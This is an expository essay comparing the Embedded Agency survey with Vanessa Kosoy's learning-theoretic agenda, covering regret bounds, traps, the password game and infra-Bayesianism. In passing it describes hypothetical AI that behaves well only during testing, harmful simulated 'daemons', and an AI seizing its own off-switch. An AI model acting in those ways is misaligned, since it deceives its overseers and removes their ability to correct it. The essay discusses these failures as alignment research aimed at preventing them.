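# How the learning-theoretic agenda turns the problems of embedded agency into learnability and regret conditions

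## The 2018 list of embedded agency problems and the learning-theoretic measure of success

Embedded agency is the problem of saying how an agent can reason and act well when it is part of the world it acts on. People, robots and computer programs are all in this position. They are smaller than the world and made of the same stuff, and other things in the world can copy, predict or break them. Most of the standard theory of rational choice instead treats the agent as separate from the world, exchanging actions and observations with it through a fixed channel.

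*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorts the problems of embedded agency into four groups. Demski and Garrabrant first posted the list in 2018. Also in 2018, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), set out her learning-theoretic agenda. It covers many of the same topics, but Kosoy judges a proposed solution by its provable properties, above all by guarantees about how well an agent performs. The list and the agenda use such different terms that it takes some work to tell whether they describe the same problems.

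### An agent outside the world and an agent inside it

Demski and Garrabrant draw the contrast with two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game, which is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, so he only has to find out which game this is. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

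Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to influence. She has no function that she can run on each possible action to compare the results. She will take a single action, and which one she takes is just another fact about the world. The survey lists four ways in which she differs from Alexei: she has no well-defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about herself and improve herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. These differences are hard to separate. For instance, an environment much bigger than the agent may contain copies of the agent, and then it is unclear which events count as the agent's outputs.

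### The four groups of problems

In the survey's sense, decision theory is about what it means for Emmy to choose. Suppose two robots run the same source code and have had the same experiences, and each must decide whether to cooperate with the other. Whether one robot should reason as if its decision controls both depends on where one draws the boundary around the robot. The usual method of scoring every action and taking the best includes no rule for drawing that boundary. Decision theory also includes the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that can prove facts about its own choice takes five dollars instead of ten.

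The problems of embedded world-models arise because Emmy is smaller than the world she has to model. A Bayesian reasoner begins with many complete hypotheses about the world and discards those that the evidence contradicts. Emmy has no room for even one complete hypothesis, so it is unclear how she should use evidence. Demski and Garrabrant group several other problems with this one: how to be uncertain about the consequences of what one already believes (logical uncertainty), how to combine coarse and fine models of the same thing, and how to learn a model of the world that includes the learner (naturalized induction).

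Robust delegation concerns agents that build successors more capable than themselves, or grow into them. The survey compares the successor's task to helping a toddler. The toddler may be too inconsistent to have clear goals, and you can make it seem to want almost anything by choosing your questions, so it is unclear what serving its goals faithfully would mean. An agent's trust in its own future self is a case of the same problem, because to an embedded agent the future self is part of the environment.

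Subsystem alignment is about conflict inside a single agent. Someone who searches a large space of programs for one that works may find a program that has an aim of its own and behaves well only during testing. The survey gives a simplified example in which you want a program that only ever prints 1, a single 0 would be a catastrophe, and you can't understand the code. To be completely sure of the program, you would have to see a number of 1s that grows with the program's length faster than any computable function, so testing can't make you certain.

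### What the survey's authors would count as progress

The abstract describes the paper as "an informal survey of obstacles". Demski and Garrabrant present the list as an "intellectual puzzle" and set aside the question of how useful it is as a strategy for making AI safe. They do think the puzzle matters for AI risk, because developers who build powerful systems while confused about agency would be in a bad position. But in most cases they don't try to link a problem on the list to a particular way in which an AI system might fail. An answer also doesn't have to be a program that anyone could run. They compare themselves to a theoretical computer scientist whose abstract model a programmer dismisses as intractable. The theorist uses the model to understand something that will also turn up in programs people do run, and never meant to run the model itself.

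"Embedded Agency" describes looking at AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, and feeling that one really understands how Alexei, the agent outside his world, works. It seeks the same understanding of Emmy, the embedded agent. On belief, it asks more specifically for foundations as strong for embedded agents as those Bayesian theory supplies for agents outside the world. This is a real standard, but it is imprecise enough that two people could disagree for years about whether a given theory meets it, and no theorem would settle the matter.

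In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), a restatement of her 2018 programme, Kosoy also starts from AIXI, but she wants something more exact from it.

### Policies, environments and AIXI

At each time step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation. The *history* is the record of all actions and observations so far. A *policy* is a function that takes a history and returns a probability for each possible next action. An *environment* is a function that takes a history and an action and returns a probability for each possible next observation. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* gives the example of a bird that chooses among levers, each of which releases seeds with some fixed probability. The levers are the environment, and "step on whichever lever has released seeds at the highest rate so far" is a policy. A *prior* gives a weight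 to each environment the agent considers possible, before it has observed anything.

AIXI combines these pieces in an agent that considers every computable environment. Each program that could be generating the agent's observations starts with the weight 2^(−n), where n is the program's length in bits, so a program that is ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. This is the Solomonoff prior, a formal version of Occam's razor. AIXI drops the programs that contradict the history, works out the rewards the remaining programs would return for each way of acting from now on, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward, though no computer can carry out this calculation.

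*Realizability* is the assumption that the prior gives positive weight to the true environment. An agent doesn't need it for pure prediction. A Bayesian who mixes many predictors gives any sequence of evidence at least the probability that a given predictor h gives it, multiplied by h's prior weight. If h started with a weight of 1/1,024, the Bayesian's predictions can be worse than h's by at most ten bits in total, whatever the world is like. There is no comparable guarantee for the agent's actions. The optimality results for AIXI's actions that Demski and Garrabrant review all assume realizability, including one for a modified AIXI that partly randomizes its actions.

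The assumption fails when AIXI's environment contains a second AIXI. AIXI performs optimally on average over environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, but AIXI itself is not computable even in that weak sense. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that such an environment therefore falls outside the first AIXI's hypotheses. People have asserted such failures for years. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to prove them formally, mainly for a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its observations.

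### Regret and learnability

To measure performance, let every step carry a loss between 0 and 1: for the bird, 0 if seeds come out and 1 if they don't. Later steps count for less, by a discount factor γ just below 1, and the total loss is

(1 − γ) × (ℓ₀ + γℓ₁ + γ²ℓ₂ + …),

where ℓ₀, ℓ₁ and so on are the losses at successive steps. This is a weighted average loss per step, so it also lies between 0 and 1. The closer γ is to 1, the further ahead the agent looks. Write L(π, μ) for the expected total loss of policy π in environment μ. The *regret* of π in μ is then

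Regret(π, μ) = L(π, μ) − min over π′ of L(π′, μ).

Regret compares the agent with the best policy for someone who knew from the start that the environment was μ. A *regret bound* is an upper limit on regret that holds for every environment in some class. The class is *learnable* if one can choose a policy for each γ so that, as γ approaches 1, regret goes to zero in every environment of the class. The agent doesn't have to perform well immediately, because a higher γ reduces the weight of each early mistake and so gives it more time to learn.

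The bird has two levers. One releases seeds 90% of the time and the other 50%, but the bird doesn't know which is which. (Learning theorists call this a two-armed bandit, after the slot machine.) The bird steps on each lever n times, then stays for good with the one that released seeds more often. During the trial it spends n steps on the worse lever. Each of these steps loses 0.4 in reward on average and has a weight of at most 1 − γ, so the trial adds at most 0.4 × n × (1 − γ) to the regret. The bird may also settle on the wrong lever, which adds at most 0.4 to the regret. The probability of this is at most e^(−0.08n) by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far averages stray from their expected values.

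With γ = 0.9999 and n = 100, the two parts sum to less than 0.0042. With γ = 0.999999 and n = 1,000, they sum to about 0.0004. If n grows in proportion to 1/√(1 − γ), as it does in these two cases, both parts go to zero whichever lever is the good one. The same argument works for any other pair of payout rates, with a different constant in the exponent, so the class of all two-lever environments is learnable.

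Now suppose the agent has two unmarked buttons instead of the levers, and its first press is final. In world 1, button A gives a loss of 0 at every step from then on, and button B gives a loss of 1 at every step. In world 2 the losses are swapped. A policy that presses A with probability p has a regret of 1 − p in world 1 and p in world 2. These add up to 1, so the regret is at least one half in at least one of the worlds, for every p and every γ. Patience doesn't help, because the agent sees nothing before the press that could distinguish the worlds. Pressing the wrong button is a *trap*, an irreversible transition after which good performance is no longer possible. A class containing only one of these worlds is learnable, because a policy can always press the right button for that world, but the class containing both is not. AIXI's hypotheses include pairs like this, which is why, as Kosoy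 observes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, AIXI satisfies no regret bound over the class of all computable environments.

A Bayesian can still choose between the two buttons. With a prior weight of 0.4 on world 1 and 0.6 on world 2, the Bayes-optimal policy presses B and has an expected loss of 0.4. But if world 1 is the real one, that policy has a regret of 1. Kosoy thinks a theory of intelligence needs more than Bayes-optimality. On her account, an agent has learned which hypothesis is true when its behaviour converges to what is optimal under that hypothesis. We also live in only one universe, so an algorithm's good average performance over a large ensemble of universes doesn't explain why it should do well in ours.

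Regret also has an awkward feature, which is that learnability depends partly on how the theorist divides uncertainty into separate hypotheses. If we describe the button problem as a single world in which a hidden fair coin decides which button is good, every policy has an expected loss of one half, and therefore zero regret. Yet the agent's prospects are no better than if it had treated the two possibilities as separate, equally likely worlds.

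### Whether the two describe the same problem

A regret or learnability condition may replace the problems on the 2018 list with different problems instead of expressing them. One reason to suspect this is that the definition of regret takes a minimum over other policies the agent might have had in the same environment. To write down this minimum, one must already have separated the agent from the world in a way that lets other agents take its place. Demski and Garrabrant remark that this separation is "most of the work" in any decision problem. The definition treats an environment as a function of the agent's actions, like Alexei's game.

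The translation looks much closer for other items. The problem of small agents in the survey is partly that leaving the true world out of the hypothesis space "ruins a number of theoretical guarantees", and restoring those guarantees would solve that part of the problem as stated. Kosoy's later work also departs from the classical definitions. It allows hypotheses that leave some facts about the world open (credal sets) and changes what an environment may depend on, so an objection to the formula above may not apply to later versions.

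Traps are central for Kosoy, while the survey mentions them only in passing, in its discussion of subsystem alignment. The survey's delegation problem is hard to express in terms of regret, because its question about the toddler begins with someone whose goals are unclear, and calculating regret requires first writing down a loss function.

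## The learning-theoretic agenda's own problem list and method

Kosoy's 2018 essay on the learning-theoretic agenda starts from AIXI, lists four problems with it, and sketches research that might solve them. The essay is informal and contains no new theorems. Kosoy later wrote that without a prize for alignment writing she probably wouldn't have written it, or not until much later, because she is reluctant to publish anything without a non-trivial theorem.

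### Four flaws of AIXI

One flaw of AIXI is that it satisfies no useful regret bound, because the environments it considers include traps. Another, which Kosoy calls *Cartesian duality*, is that AIXI's calculations assume the environment can't affect the program the agent is running. This assumption fails for a robot, because someone could break into its computer and rewrite the software. Kosoy thinks this flaw is closely related to traps. One can treat the rewriting as a move into a state that the agent never leaves, and give that state whatever value the universe is likely to have without the agent. But the agent can't learn from experience to avoid this state, because once it has entered, it is too late to use what it learned.

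The third flaw is *irreflexivity*, Kosoy's name for AIXI's lack of guarantees in a world that contains another AIXI. More modest agents have a version of the same problem, because the real world is more complex than they are but their hypotheses have to be simpler. Kosoy proposes allowing hypotheses that describe only part of the environment.

The last problems are decision-theoretic paradoxes such as Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box with money only if it expects you to leave a second box alone. AIXI looks like a causal decision theorist, an agent that considers only what its action will cause, and such agents do badly here. Kosoy is less sure that this is a flaw, because philosophers usually assume that the agent already has a model of the problem, whereas AIXI has to learn one. She expects it to learn to take one box if the game repeats. Her working hypothesis in 2018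 was that solving irreflexivity would solve or dissolve most of decision theory, with some help from value learning and self-modification.

Kosoy hoped these repairs would lead to one optimality condition, a regret bound strong and general enough to serve as a definition of intelligence. She uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to make choices that promote one's goals in an environment one doesn't fully know. Having certain values would then mean being intelligent with respect to them.

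This plan depends on intelligence having a useful mathematical theory, which Kosoy doesn't expect of every subject (Rococo architecture, for example). She conjectures that natural concepts have such theories, and she considers intelligence a natural concept, partly because it does so much to shape the physical world. She is less confident about whether a strong AI could run on a simple mathematical algorithm or would need a mass of heuristics found by trial and error. Human evolution gives her some evidence for the simple algorithm, because people evolved to survive in one kind of environment but can also land on the moon. That would be a strange coincidence if human intelligence were a collection of unrelated tricks, each fitted to one ancestral problem. A reader of the 2018 essay suggested a third possibility, that intelligence consists of many innovations that each help a little with a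 fairly broad range of tasks. Kosoy found this plausible, but she thought only a few of the innovations would matter for coarse measures of performance, such as whether an algorithm runs in polynomial time. If so, the theory would also be quite coarse, and an agent would rate the same as one a thousand times faster.

### Which list came first

Kosoy's essay came before the survey. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018), who ran the prize, gave the essay first place among entries received between April 15 and June 30, 2018. Their next round was for work posted publicly between July 15 and December 31. In *Announcement*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev gave one of that round's two first prizes to the Embedded Agency sequence, whose last post, MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities* (2018), is dated November 8.

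Despite this order, the two lists are not independent. A lecture notice from July 2018 describes Kosoy as a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Demski and Garrabrant worked, and MIRI had been working on such questions for years. An earlier document, *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, argues that designing an aligned smarter-than-human system has theoretical prerequisites beyond those for designing a misaligned one, and that researchers can begin on them now. MIRI (2016) announced that half of its team would spend most of their time on a second agenda, about machine learning, alongside the existing one. Kosoy, Demski and Garrabrant all kept the premise that theory has to come early, as well as some of the puzzles. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy mentioned Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging as problems MIRI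 had been writing about.

### The 2023 list

By 2023 Kosoy's list had changed. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists five key problems, beginning with *computational resource constraints*. No computer can run AIXI. Restricting its hypotheses to fast programs usually gives an agent that a computer could run in principle, but not in a reasonable time. Efficient algorithms exist for some small worlds where the agent can get from any state to any other. In worlds with traps, even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast general method and most computer scientists doubt there is one. This is true even when the agent has only a few hypotheses, all of them deterministic.

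*Frequentist guarantees*, such as regret bounds, hold for each possible environment and not just on average. Kosoy lists three obstacles to them. One is traps, which get worse when other agents are present, because those agents remember what you did and you may be unable to undo it. Another is the password guessing game, which was not in the 2018 essay. The third is non-realizability, which includes what she used to call irreflexivity.

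*Value ontology* concerns agents that care about things they don't observe. AIXI's utility depends only on its own observations, but a person may care about how many people have malaria, including people they will never hear of. Replacing the unobserved quantity with the agent's best estimate is a problem because the estimate averages over many possible universes, while a regret bound is supposed to hold in each one. Agents with different sensors would also have no shared terms for comparing their goals, so it would be unclear what it means for their preferences to be aligned.

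Kosoy's fourth problem is *Cartesian privilege*. Scientists call a theory simple when it has simple equations for particles or fields. AIXI instead favours hypotheses that simply describe its own inputs and outputs, as if a physicist had to write the laws of nature in terms of the colours on one person's retina. If nobody could ever break into the agent's computer, that would remove the Cartesian duality problem of 2018 but not this one.

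The final item, *descriptive agent theory*, is about recognizing agents and working out what they want. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined a measure of intelligence that scores any policy by its expected reward across all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones. Using it requires choosing the goal in advance. Inferring the goal from behaviour is hard, because one can credit any policy with the goal of behaving in exactly that way. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued on such grounds that behaviour alone can't reveal an agent's goals, but Kosoy disagrees.

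The decision-theoretic paradoxes are no longer a separate item on the list. By 2021 Kosoy thought infra-Bayesianism, the theory of partial hypotheses she had developed with Alexander Appel, had dealt with them. On AXRP she claimed that it "basically solves all the paradoxes", then narrowed this to a very large class of them.

### How the lists match the survey

The table compares Kosoy's two lists with the survey by Demski and Garrabrant. "Research topic" marks subjects that Kosoy's 2018 essay includes in its research programme but does not list among the four flaws of AIXI.

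| Embedded Agency survey | Kosoy's 2018 essay | Kosoy's 2023 list |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory: choosing when others copy or predict the agent | Decision-theoretic paradoxes | No separate item |
| Decision theory: reasoning about one's own choice (five-and-ten problem) | No counterpart | No counterpart |
| World-models: a world too big for the agent to model | Irreflexivity | Non-realizability; computational constraints |
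| World-models: naturalized induction | Cartesian duality, in part | Cartesian privilege |
| World-models: logical uncertainty | No separate item | No separate item |
| World-models: combining coarse and fine models | Hierarchies of scale (research topic) | Value ontology, in part |
| Robust delegation: serving someone whose goals are unclear | Value learning (research topic) | Descriptive agent theory, in part |
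| Robust delegation: trusting one's future self | Self-improvement (research topic, low priority) | No counterpart |
| Subsystem alignment | "Daemons" (research topic) | Descriptive agent theory, in part |
| Mentioned only in passing | Traps | Traps |
| No counterpart | No counterpart | Password guessing games |

The closest matches are in the problems of world-models. Logical uncertainty appears indirectly, because an agent with limited computing power can't know everything that follows from its beliefs, as Kosoy remarked in 2018. Value ontology is a looser match. An agent that switches from modeling the world in terms of people to modeling it in terms of atoms has to work out what its values refer to in the new model, but Kosoy's problem arises even if the model never changes.

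Delegation and subsystem alignment overlap mostly with the part of the 2018 programme that Kosoy didn't derive from AIXI's flaws. That part includes the problem of "daemons", which are agents with harmful aims of their own that an AI simulates while reasoning. Descriptive agent theory would help to detect such agents and to tell what an imperfectly rational person values, but the survey calls for more than detecting problems.

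Kosoy also uses the term "embedded agency" more narrowly than Demski and Garrabrant do. On AXRP she called it a question that MIRI had been "promoting as one of the important problems", said it was closely related to non-realizability, and mentioned a programme for applying infra-Bayesianism to it. She explained that it concerns agents that are part of the physical world. She then brought up reflection and decision theory as further topics, although Demski and Garrabrant's survey of embedded agency includes both. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* cites Demski and Garrabrant as "related prior work" on Cartesian privilege, which is one of the five items on Kosoy's list.

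David Matolcsi, a mathematician who spent about three months studying infra-Bayesianism on a research fellowship and wrote a mostly critical review of it, saw a wider overlap. He used to recommend *Embedded Agency* for the motivating questions, and when the 2023 article came out he said he could now recommend it too. His review introduces infra-Bayesianism as an attempt to fix some of the shortcomings of AIXI that the survey discusses. This describes the subject matter fairly but could wrongly suggest that the theory grew out of the survey. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to the theory, traces it to the learning-theoretic agenda, and Kosoy's essay contained the idea of partial hypotheses before the survey appeared.

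### The password game

The password guessing game is a problem that arises from asking for regret bounds and has nothing to do with being embedded. An agent types bits into a terminal. After 20 bits, the terminal compares the string with a password. If the string is right, the agent gets a reward of 1 at every step for as long as it chooses to stay. If it's wrong, the agent gets nothing and starts typing again. There are no traps, because another attempt is always possible.

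This world is easy by two natural measures. Its description is short, consisting of a few rules plus 20 bits for the password. Its *diameter*, the number of steps that someone who knows the world needs to get from any state to any other, is also small, at most about 40. One might hope for a regret bound that grows only polynomially with description length and diameter. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* cites an encouraging result by Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy: in bandit problems, like the bird with its levers, regret grows with the square root of the amount of information the agent has to learn.

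Even an agent that knows the rules can only try one password after another. There are 2^20 (1,048,576) passwords. If all are equally likely, the agent needs about 524,000 attempts on average, or roughly 10.5 million steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.999999, it looks about a million steps ahead, and its average regret is about 0.95 out of a possible 1. With γ = 0.999999999, it looks about a billion steps ahead, and the regret falls to about 0.01. So the class of 20-bit password games is learnable, but very slowly.

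Longer passwords rule out the polynomial bound. Suppose the bound were proportional to the square of the description length times the square of the diameter. Lengthening the password from 20 bits to 40 would then raise the bound by a factor of at most about 16, while the average time to find the password rises by a factor of about two million.

It would be odd to call the agent unintelligent for this, because no other agent could do better. Kosoy concludes that, as with traps, the fault lies in how theorists usually define guarantees. One could accept a bound that grows exponentially with description length, but it would be nearly worthless for any hypothesis that takes a thousand bits to describe, since 2^1,000 has 302 digits. Demski and Garrabrant don't face this problem, because they don't require any particular rate of learning in their list.

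### Desiderata before algorithms

In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Steven Byrnes calls Kosoy's method "desiderata-first". One writes down precise conditions that would make any algorithm safe, then looks for an algorithm that provably satisfies them. In the more common approach, which he calls "algorithms-first", researchers take an algorithm that might lead to human-level AI and work out how to make it safe. Byrnes does this with the learning algorithms of the human brain, and others do it with today's neural networks. In her 2018 essay, Kosoy uses specific algorithms mostly to prove that a guarantee is achievable, and she says she is happy to discard them.

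In her work on *delegative reinforcement learning*, for example, Kosoy wanted a regret bound for worlds that have traps and never reset. An agent can't achieve this alone if it doesn't know where the traps are, so she added a human advisor who can take the same actions as the AI. At each step the AI either acts or lets the advisor act. According to Byrnes, she assumes that the advisor avoids traps and takes an optimal action at least some of the time. The AI takes only actions that it is fairly confident the advisor could take in that situation, and it defers to the advisor less often as it learns. Given these assumptions, the AI avoids the traps and its performance approaches the optimum.

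The proof shows exactly what one has to assume, which is a lot. A reader of the 2018 essay gave the example of an AI that plans to build a nuclear reactor with advice from someone who doesn't understand reactors. Kosoy suggested that the AI and the advisor each keep a diary of their reasoning. The advisor wouldn't build a reactor without first reading an explanation of how it works, so the AI wouldn't either. She had no formal analysis of the idea at the time.

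Kosoy compares this kind of proof to a proof in cryptography. A secure protocol won't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password, but the proof means that one only has to worry about whether its assumptions hold. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she also argues that every fundamental question about agency matters for alignment. Her reasoning is that if an AI lacks some aspect of agency that we don't understand, it is probably too weak to protect humanity from other AI systems. If it has that aspect, we don't know why or how, and it is probably misaligned. This is a much stronger claim than Demski and Garrabrant make for their puzzles. It assumes that alignment is a small target, which any significant gap in understanding is likely to make us miss. Someone who thinks alignment is more forgiving can reject the argument.

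Byrnes, who rates his own confidence as low, thinks the two methods differ less than they first appear. He disagrees with Kosoy mainly about how to prevent specific failures, such as an AI that seizes control of its own off-switch. Kosoy hopes to rule these out by proving that the AI scores well on its objective, which would imply that it won't seize the switch if doing so would score badly. Byrnes expects advanced AI to improve its model of the world through planning and deliberate thought, and he doubts anyone could prove a regret bound for such a system without ruling out the failures first.

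Byrnes also questions whether it's reasonable to treat future AI systems as roughly Bayesian. Kosoy replied that she makes no strong claims about what the algorithms do internally. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action directly, satisfies a Bayesian regret bound, although little is provable about the version that uses deep neural networks. This is a good answer to the question about Bayesian reasoning, but it does little to address Byrnes's other worry, because Q-learning doesn't plan how to improve its own thinking.

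### Learning and thinking

An advisor can tell an AI about traps, but humanity as a whole has survived so far without an advisor. In the 2018 essay, Kosoy speculated that we have been lucky to live in an environment where one person or a small group can't easily ruin everyone, and where large numbers of people rarely try the same untested thing at once. Human history would then be a bit like a learning process in which each life is one trial.

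A critic in the comments replied that people avoid disasters by thinking and not only by learning. The critic argued that nobody is born knowing that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) destroy the ozone layer, and nobody could discover it alone in one lifetime. Countries can't learn how nuclear deterrence works by starting nuclear wars, either. Kosoy answered that she uses "learning" to mean only that the agent doesn't know the true environment at the start. The agent may think as much as it likes, and it needn't test an action that it already knows is bad. She added that governments acted on CFCs only after some of the damage was apparent.

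I think this settles the objection as the critic first put it.

The critic also raised a harder case, about learning algorithms that pick a hypothesis at random, weighted by its estimated probability, and act on it for a while. If such an agent assigns a 5% chance to nuclear war being good, perhaps because it would eliminate other destructive technology, it will start a war in about one in twenty of these periods. Kosoy thought a better agent would presumably discard the pro-war hypothesis early. She had an idea for how to formalize this, but no proof.

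The critic advised giving up on guarantees for every environment and looking for something more like AIXI, with a fixed prior that suits our world. Kosoy objected that Bayesian agents with simple priors often do very badly in particular worlds. For example, an agent that finds it plausible that lifting its left arm will send it to hell never lifts the arm, so it never learns otherwise. She also thought that an agent's success in our world shouldn't be a coincidence. The critic answered that it needn't be, since evolution selects the priors that work from among many, but agreed that we still need to explain why any simple prior does well in our universe.

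Kosoy's preferred explanation was that by the time we reach a trap, we have usually learned enough to avoid it. She hadn't found a rigorous version of this, and she worried that it might just amount to assuming that the prior is learnable.

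## Non-realizability: learning about a world larger than the agent's models

Demski and Garrabrant ask how an agent can model a world that contains it. A Bayesian agent in this position cannot include a true description of the world in its prior, which sometimes does little harm but sometimes causes failures from which the agent never recovers.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* has an example of each, about an agent that predicts coin flips. The agent assumes that every flip comes from the same coin and initially considers all biases equally likely. After h heads in n flips, it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) on the next flip. Suppose the flips alternate between heads and tails. No coin with a fixed bias does this reliably, so the truth is outside the prior, but the agent's estimate settles at 1/2, which is as close as it can get. Now suppose the sequence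 is 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. After 31 flips the agent has seen 21 heads and 10 tails, so it gives heads a probability of 2/3 just as a run of 32 tails begins. It favours heads for the first 11 of them. The same thing happens in every later run, so the agent favours the wrong outcome about a third of the time, however long it watches.

*On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors* proves that when the prior covers the truth, some Bayesian predictor performs as well as any other predictor, up to a term that grows only logarithmically with the number of observations.

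Non-realizability is a bigger problem for choosing actions than for making predictions. Matolcsi, the critic of infra-Bayesianism, describes a policy that does very well in every environment the agent considers but fails completely in one it doesn't consider. Action X costs nothing and action Y costs 1, so the agent should always choose X. All its hypotheses are bandits, in which each observation is a fresh random draw that depends only on the latest action. The policy plays Y while the observations alternate between 0 and 1, and switches to X for good when the pattern breaks. In a bandit the pattern soon breaks, so with a discount factor of 0.999 the policy's regret is below 0.003 in every environment of the class. In an environment where the observations always alternate, the policy plays Y forever and has a regret of 1.

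On AXRP, Kosoy blamed the problem on a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". All of a Bayesian agent's hypotheses are easy to compute, so the agent is certain that the world is too, and no evidence can change that belief.

A reader of *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* doubted that complexity matters this much. Suppose an unknown function assigns a number to every network of points, and the agent knows that this number is either the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to each other or the size of the largest group with no links. Nobody knows an efficient way to compute either in general. But the agent can ask about a network of ten points that are all linked, where the answer is 10 if the function measures linked groups and 1 if it measures unlinked ones. Someone replied that such cases are contrived, and that nobody could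 write down a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe. The example shows that an agent needn't be able to simulate something to identify it, but the reply seems right about the real world.

### Agents that model each other

A prior that satisfies realizability has a *grain of truth*. This is hard to achieve when the world contains another agent of the same kind. Suppose two agents repeatedly choose 0 or 1, and the first wins if the choices match and the second if they differ. The first agent's prior has to include the second agent's policy, which depends on the second agent's beliefs about the first. A prior over all computable policies doesn't help, because a best response to it is generally not computable. Each agent's policy is then missing from the other's prior, as with two AIXIs.

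One answer uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. Given a program and a number p, the oracle reports whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. A program could create a contradiction by asking about itself, with p = 1/2, and then doing the opposite of what the oracle predicts. The oracle avoids this by randomizing. If it answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so the true probability equals p, and the definition permits either answer in that case.

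In 2016 Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein used reflective oracles to solve the grain-of-truth problem for a large class of agents. They considered every policy that a program can compute with such an oracle, and showed that a Bayes-optimal policy for a prior over this class is itself in the class. Two Bayesian agents can therefore each have a prior that includes the other's policy.

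However, both agents have to use the same oracle. Many oracles fit the definition, and they can disagree when the probability equals p, so an agent's prior may not include an agent that uses a different oracle. No computer can run such an oracle exactly. The solution also makes the agent as powerful as anything in its world, whereas the survey is about agents that are smaller than their world.

### Hypotheses that leave something open

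In her 2018 essay, Kosoy represents a partial hypothesis as a set of environments. The agent supposes that the true environment is in the set but assigns no probabilities within it, which is known as Knightian uncertainty. Kosoy and Appel (who writes as Diffractor) built infra-Bayesianism on this idea. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, they explain that they want the agent to behave well in any environment with an easily computed property it can exploit, even if the rest of the environment is too complex to compute.

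The simplest such hypothesis is a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions that is closed (it contains its limit points) and convex (it contains every probabilistic mixture of its members). Requiring convexity doesn't change the agent's worst case, because a mixture of environments is never worse for the agent than the worst environment in it.

Under the *maximin* rule, the agent scores each policy by its expected reward in the worst environment that the hypothesis allows, and picks the policy with the highest score. Kosoy and Appel call the imagined opponent who picks the environment Murphy. Murphy knows the agent's policy, but can only pick an environment that the hypothesis allows. Suppose the bird from earlier believes that lever A releases seeds with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, and lever B with a probability between 0.2 and 1. The maximin rule selects A, because its lowest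 possible probability is 0.5, compared with 0.2 for B. If the bird used the midpoint of each range instead, it would choose B, with 0.6 compared with 0.55 for A.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* argues for this rule with a bet. Omega, a very good predictor, has two yes-no questions, and for each one "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be right. It asks Bob one of them. He can decline, but if he answers, he gains $1.10 for being right and loses $1 for being wrong. Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that his answers have no connection with which question he gets, so he expects to gain 5 cents a round. But Omega predicts his answers and asks him a question he will get wrong, if there is one. Bob wins only if he would answer both questions correctly, which has a one in four chance, so he loses 47.5 cents a round on average.

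Ingrid, who is infra-Bayesian, uses a credal set that includes every way Omega might choose the question. In the worst case she would lose as much as Bob, so she declines and loses nothing. Bob could also decline if he dropped his assumption about Omega. The example therefore counts only against Bayesians who give no weight to the possibility that the questions depend on their answers. Kosoy argues that an agent in a world more complex than itself will always give no weight to some possibility like this.

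### The learnability condition

The 2018 essay extends learnability to sets of environments. A class H of hypotheses is learnable if the agent has a policy π\*_γ for each discount factor γ such that, for every hypothesis Φ in H,

lim (γ → 1) [ max over π of min over μ in Φ of E(μ, π)[U_γ] − min over μ in Φ of E(μ, π\*_γ)[U_γ] ] = 0.

Here μ is a single environment in Φ, and π is any policy. U_γ is the total discounted reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so it equals 1 minus the total loss used earlier. E(μ, π)[U_γ] is its expected value when policy π runs in environment μ. The first term in the brackets is the best guarantee available to someone who knows only that Φ is true. The second term is the guarantee that the agent's policy has under Φ. The agent has to close the gap between them for every hypothesis in the class, without knowing in advance which are true. If each Φ contains only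 one environment, Murphy has nothing to choose, and the condition becomes the classical one.

Suppose the true environment is in Φ, and the best guarantee under Φ is 0.7. Once γ is close enough to 1, the agent's policy earns at least 0.69 in every environment in Φ, and therefore in the true one. If the true environment also belongs to another hypothesis in the class whose best guarantee is 0.9, the agent earns at least 0.89 for large enough γ. Neither result requires knowing anything else about the true environment.

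Some classes of this kind are easy to learn, such as those whose hypotheses, like the bird's, put a fixed credal set on the outcome of each lever. The bird can mostly use the lever with the best record and keep trying the others, but less and less often. If A guarantees 0.5, Murphy can't keep A's long-run average below 0.5. He can make B look better than A for a while, but only by letting B release more seeds. A class that contains the two-button trap is still unlearnable, because a single environment is also a credal set.

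A prior ζ over these hypotheses gives each one a probability. Murphy can't change these probabilities, but he chooses an environment separately within each hypothesis. The agent maximizes the sum of

ζ(Φ) × min over μ in Φ of E(μ, π)[U_γ]

over all the hypotheses. If H is countable and learnable, and ζ gives every hypothesis a positive weight, a policy that maximizes this sum learns the class. The average shortfall across the hypotheses goes to zero, and a hypothesis with a weight of 0.01 can't have a shortfall more than a hundred times the average.

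### From credal sets to infradistributions

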